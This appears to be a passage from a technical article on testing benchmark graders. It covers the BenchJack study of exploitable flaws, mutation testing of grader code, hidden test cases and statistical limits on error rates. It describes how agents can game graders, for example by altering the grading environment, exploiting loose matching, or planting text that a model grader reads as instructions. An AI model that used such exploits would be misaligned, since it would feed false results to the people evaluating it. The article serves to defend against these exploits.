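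BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Four of the eight classes concern how graders read answers:

- string matching so loose that a reply can match without answering the question;
- gaps in the scoring logic, such as an error during grading that later code doesn't count as a failure;
- graders that run part of a reply as code;
- replies that a model grader may read as instructions.

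In many benchmarks, the most damaging flaws let the agent alter the environment in which the grader ran or change a result that the grader relied on. Wang and colleagues name loose string matching as a main flaw in only one benchmark, where the agent could also reach the reference answers. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence about graders that only read text.

A coding agent then tried to repair each benchmark. The original attack almost always stopped working, but BenchJack ran again and often found another. Only four repairs reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues continued with four better-designed benchmarks, alternating attacks and repairs for three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on these four, and to 0% on WebArena and OSWorld. ("Near 100%" is generous for AgentBench, which started below 90%.)

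A share of 0% means that BenchJack found no attack, though a different search might. The same coding agent, Claude Code, carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. A repaired grader that rejected all work would also reach 0%, so a developer should run legitimate solutions after each repair.

Wang and colleagues also turned their findings into a checklist of 30 questions. For scoring code, they recommend adversarial cases in the unit tests and inputs that should *not* match after normalisation. They also recommend never running a reply as code and counting crashed tasks in the total. One of the simplest tests, which requires no labelling, is to send an empty reply to every task and treat any score above zero as an error.

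### Planting bugs in the grader

A large corpus can still miss a defect. To measure how good a set of tests is, programmers use mutation testing: they plant one bug at a time in working code, run the tests and count how many bugs they catch. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) counts a planted bug as caught if at least one test gives a different output from before. The mutation score is

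bugs caught / (bugs caught + bugs missed)

The table applies this to the answer-field grader and the fourteen replies.

| Planted bug | Reply whose verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Skips the check on the numbers | Answer: 12\*6-4\*12 = 24 |
| Ignores repeats when it compares the numbers | Answer: 12\*6-4\*12 = 24 |
| Accepts "no solution" for every puzzle | Answer: no solution (for 4, 4, 6, 12) |
| Uses the first expression if there is no "Answer:" line | (12-4-4)\*6, or (12-4)\*6, makes 24 |
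| Uses floating-point numbers but still requires exactly 24 | none |
| Allows division that rounds down | none |
| Accepts any number after the equals sign | none |
| Reads the last of several "Answer:" lines | none |

The corpus catches four of the eight bugs, and adding one case for each missed bug would catch the rest. The solution 8/(3-8/3) for the puzzle 3, 3, 8, 8 would reveal the rounding error, and 6\*4+4//12 would reveal the wrong kind of division. "Answer: (12-4-4)\*6 = 25" and a reply with two conflicting "Answer:" lines would catch the other two.

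The score leaves out changes to the code that can't affect any verdict. For example, a developer might keep the exact fractions but accept any value within a billionth of 24. With numbers up to 13, no wrong expression comes that close, so no reply could reveal the change.

The count of planted bugs caught can be wrong if some tests were already failing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), on a program that checks bundles of evidence, describes a test run in which two tests were failing before any bugs were planted. The test program therefore reported a failure every time, and the author's script counted all 119 bugs as caught. The same would happen with the answer-field grader, which gets four of the fourteen replies wrong in its original state. A tester should therefore compare the verdict on each reply before and after planting a bug, instead of checking whether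 the whole run passes.

Testers also need a rule for planted bugs that make the grader hang. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) counts wrong outputs and crashes as catches but not hangs, so some of its scores are lower limits. For a grader that runs out of time on some replies, counting hangs as a separate outcome may be more useful.

Planted bugs may also differ from the ones programmers make. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) therefore collected 250 historical bugs that existing tests had missed, all in code that connects language models to tools and other software. A program that generates new tests found 43 of them (17.2%), but only 15 (6.0%) without information about what the code was supposed to do. Developers of a grader can run a similar test with their own version history by restoring the code from just before each bug fix and checking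 whether the corpus catches the bug, leaving out any case they added because of it.

A tester can weaken a model grader's prompt, since the grader has no code in which to plant a wrong comparison. The mpt.solutions author removed the instructions that told the grader to distrust students' text. Claude Sonnet 5 still rejected all 12 adversarial answers, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted one, which repeated the marking criteria. One changed verdict could be chance, but it is a reason to rerun the corpus after switching to a cheaper model.

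Testers can also damage the material that a model grader judges and count how often the grader detects the damage. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) does this with diagrams of software designs and recommends the method for quick comparisons, but people still have to check for false alarms and for mistakes that the planted damage doesn't cover.

### Hidden cases

A developer who can see a failing case may repair the grader for that case alone. For example, adding "not impossible" to a list of exceptions fixes the verdict on "It is not impossible to make 24". But the grader would still accept "It is hardly impossible to make 24".

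A second person can prevent this by keeping some cases hidden from whoever repairs the grader. Each defect should have both visible and hidden cases, with different wording. The second person runs the hidden ones and reports only how many failed for each defect. Twins should be either both visible or both hidden, because seeing one reveals much of the other. If someone uses a hidden case to guide a repair, it no longer counts as hidden and needs a replacement.

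*AutoVerifier* took a similar precaution. It built the grader's rules from one set of errors, then froze the rules, their order, the parser, the fallback model's prompt and the scoring scripts before testing the grader on four separate benchmarks, including VerifyBench and VerifierBench.

### What a clean test run proves

To estimate an error rate, a tester needs a random sample of real replies with known correct verdicts. Passing every case in a corpus doesn't give that rate, because testers choose the cases for their difficulty.

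If a grader makes no errors on 300 random replies, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%. A grader with error rate p has a (1 - p)^n chance of making no errors on n random replies, and for 300 replies that chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

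| Random replies without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error among 300 replies raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. False acceptances and false rejections need separate limits. If 240 of the 300 replies are correct and 60 are wrong, a run with no errors gives an upper limit of 1.25% for the false rejection rate and 5% for the false acceptance rate.

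*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, gives the same limit but also advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the effects. For a grader, this means asking how the testers established the correct verdicts. If they only skimmed the replies, they may have missed errors. The replies must also be independent, and rewrites of the same answer are not.

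Above all, the limit applies only to replies drawn in the same way as the sample, so it may not hold for another model or prompt, or for the same model after training. The model in Lyu and colleagues' study wrote contentless replies on its own only about once in 9,200 attempts. A random sample of 300 would have about a 97% chance of containing none of these, so a grader that accepted every contentless reply would probably pass the test, although including one such reply in the corpus would reveal the defect.
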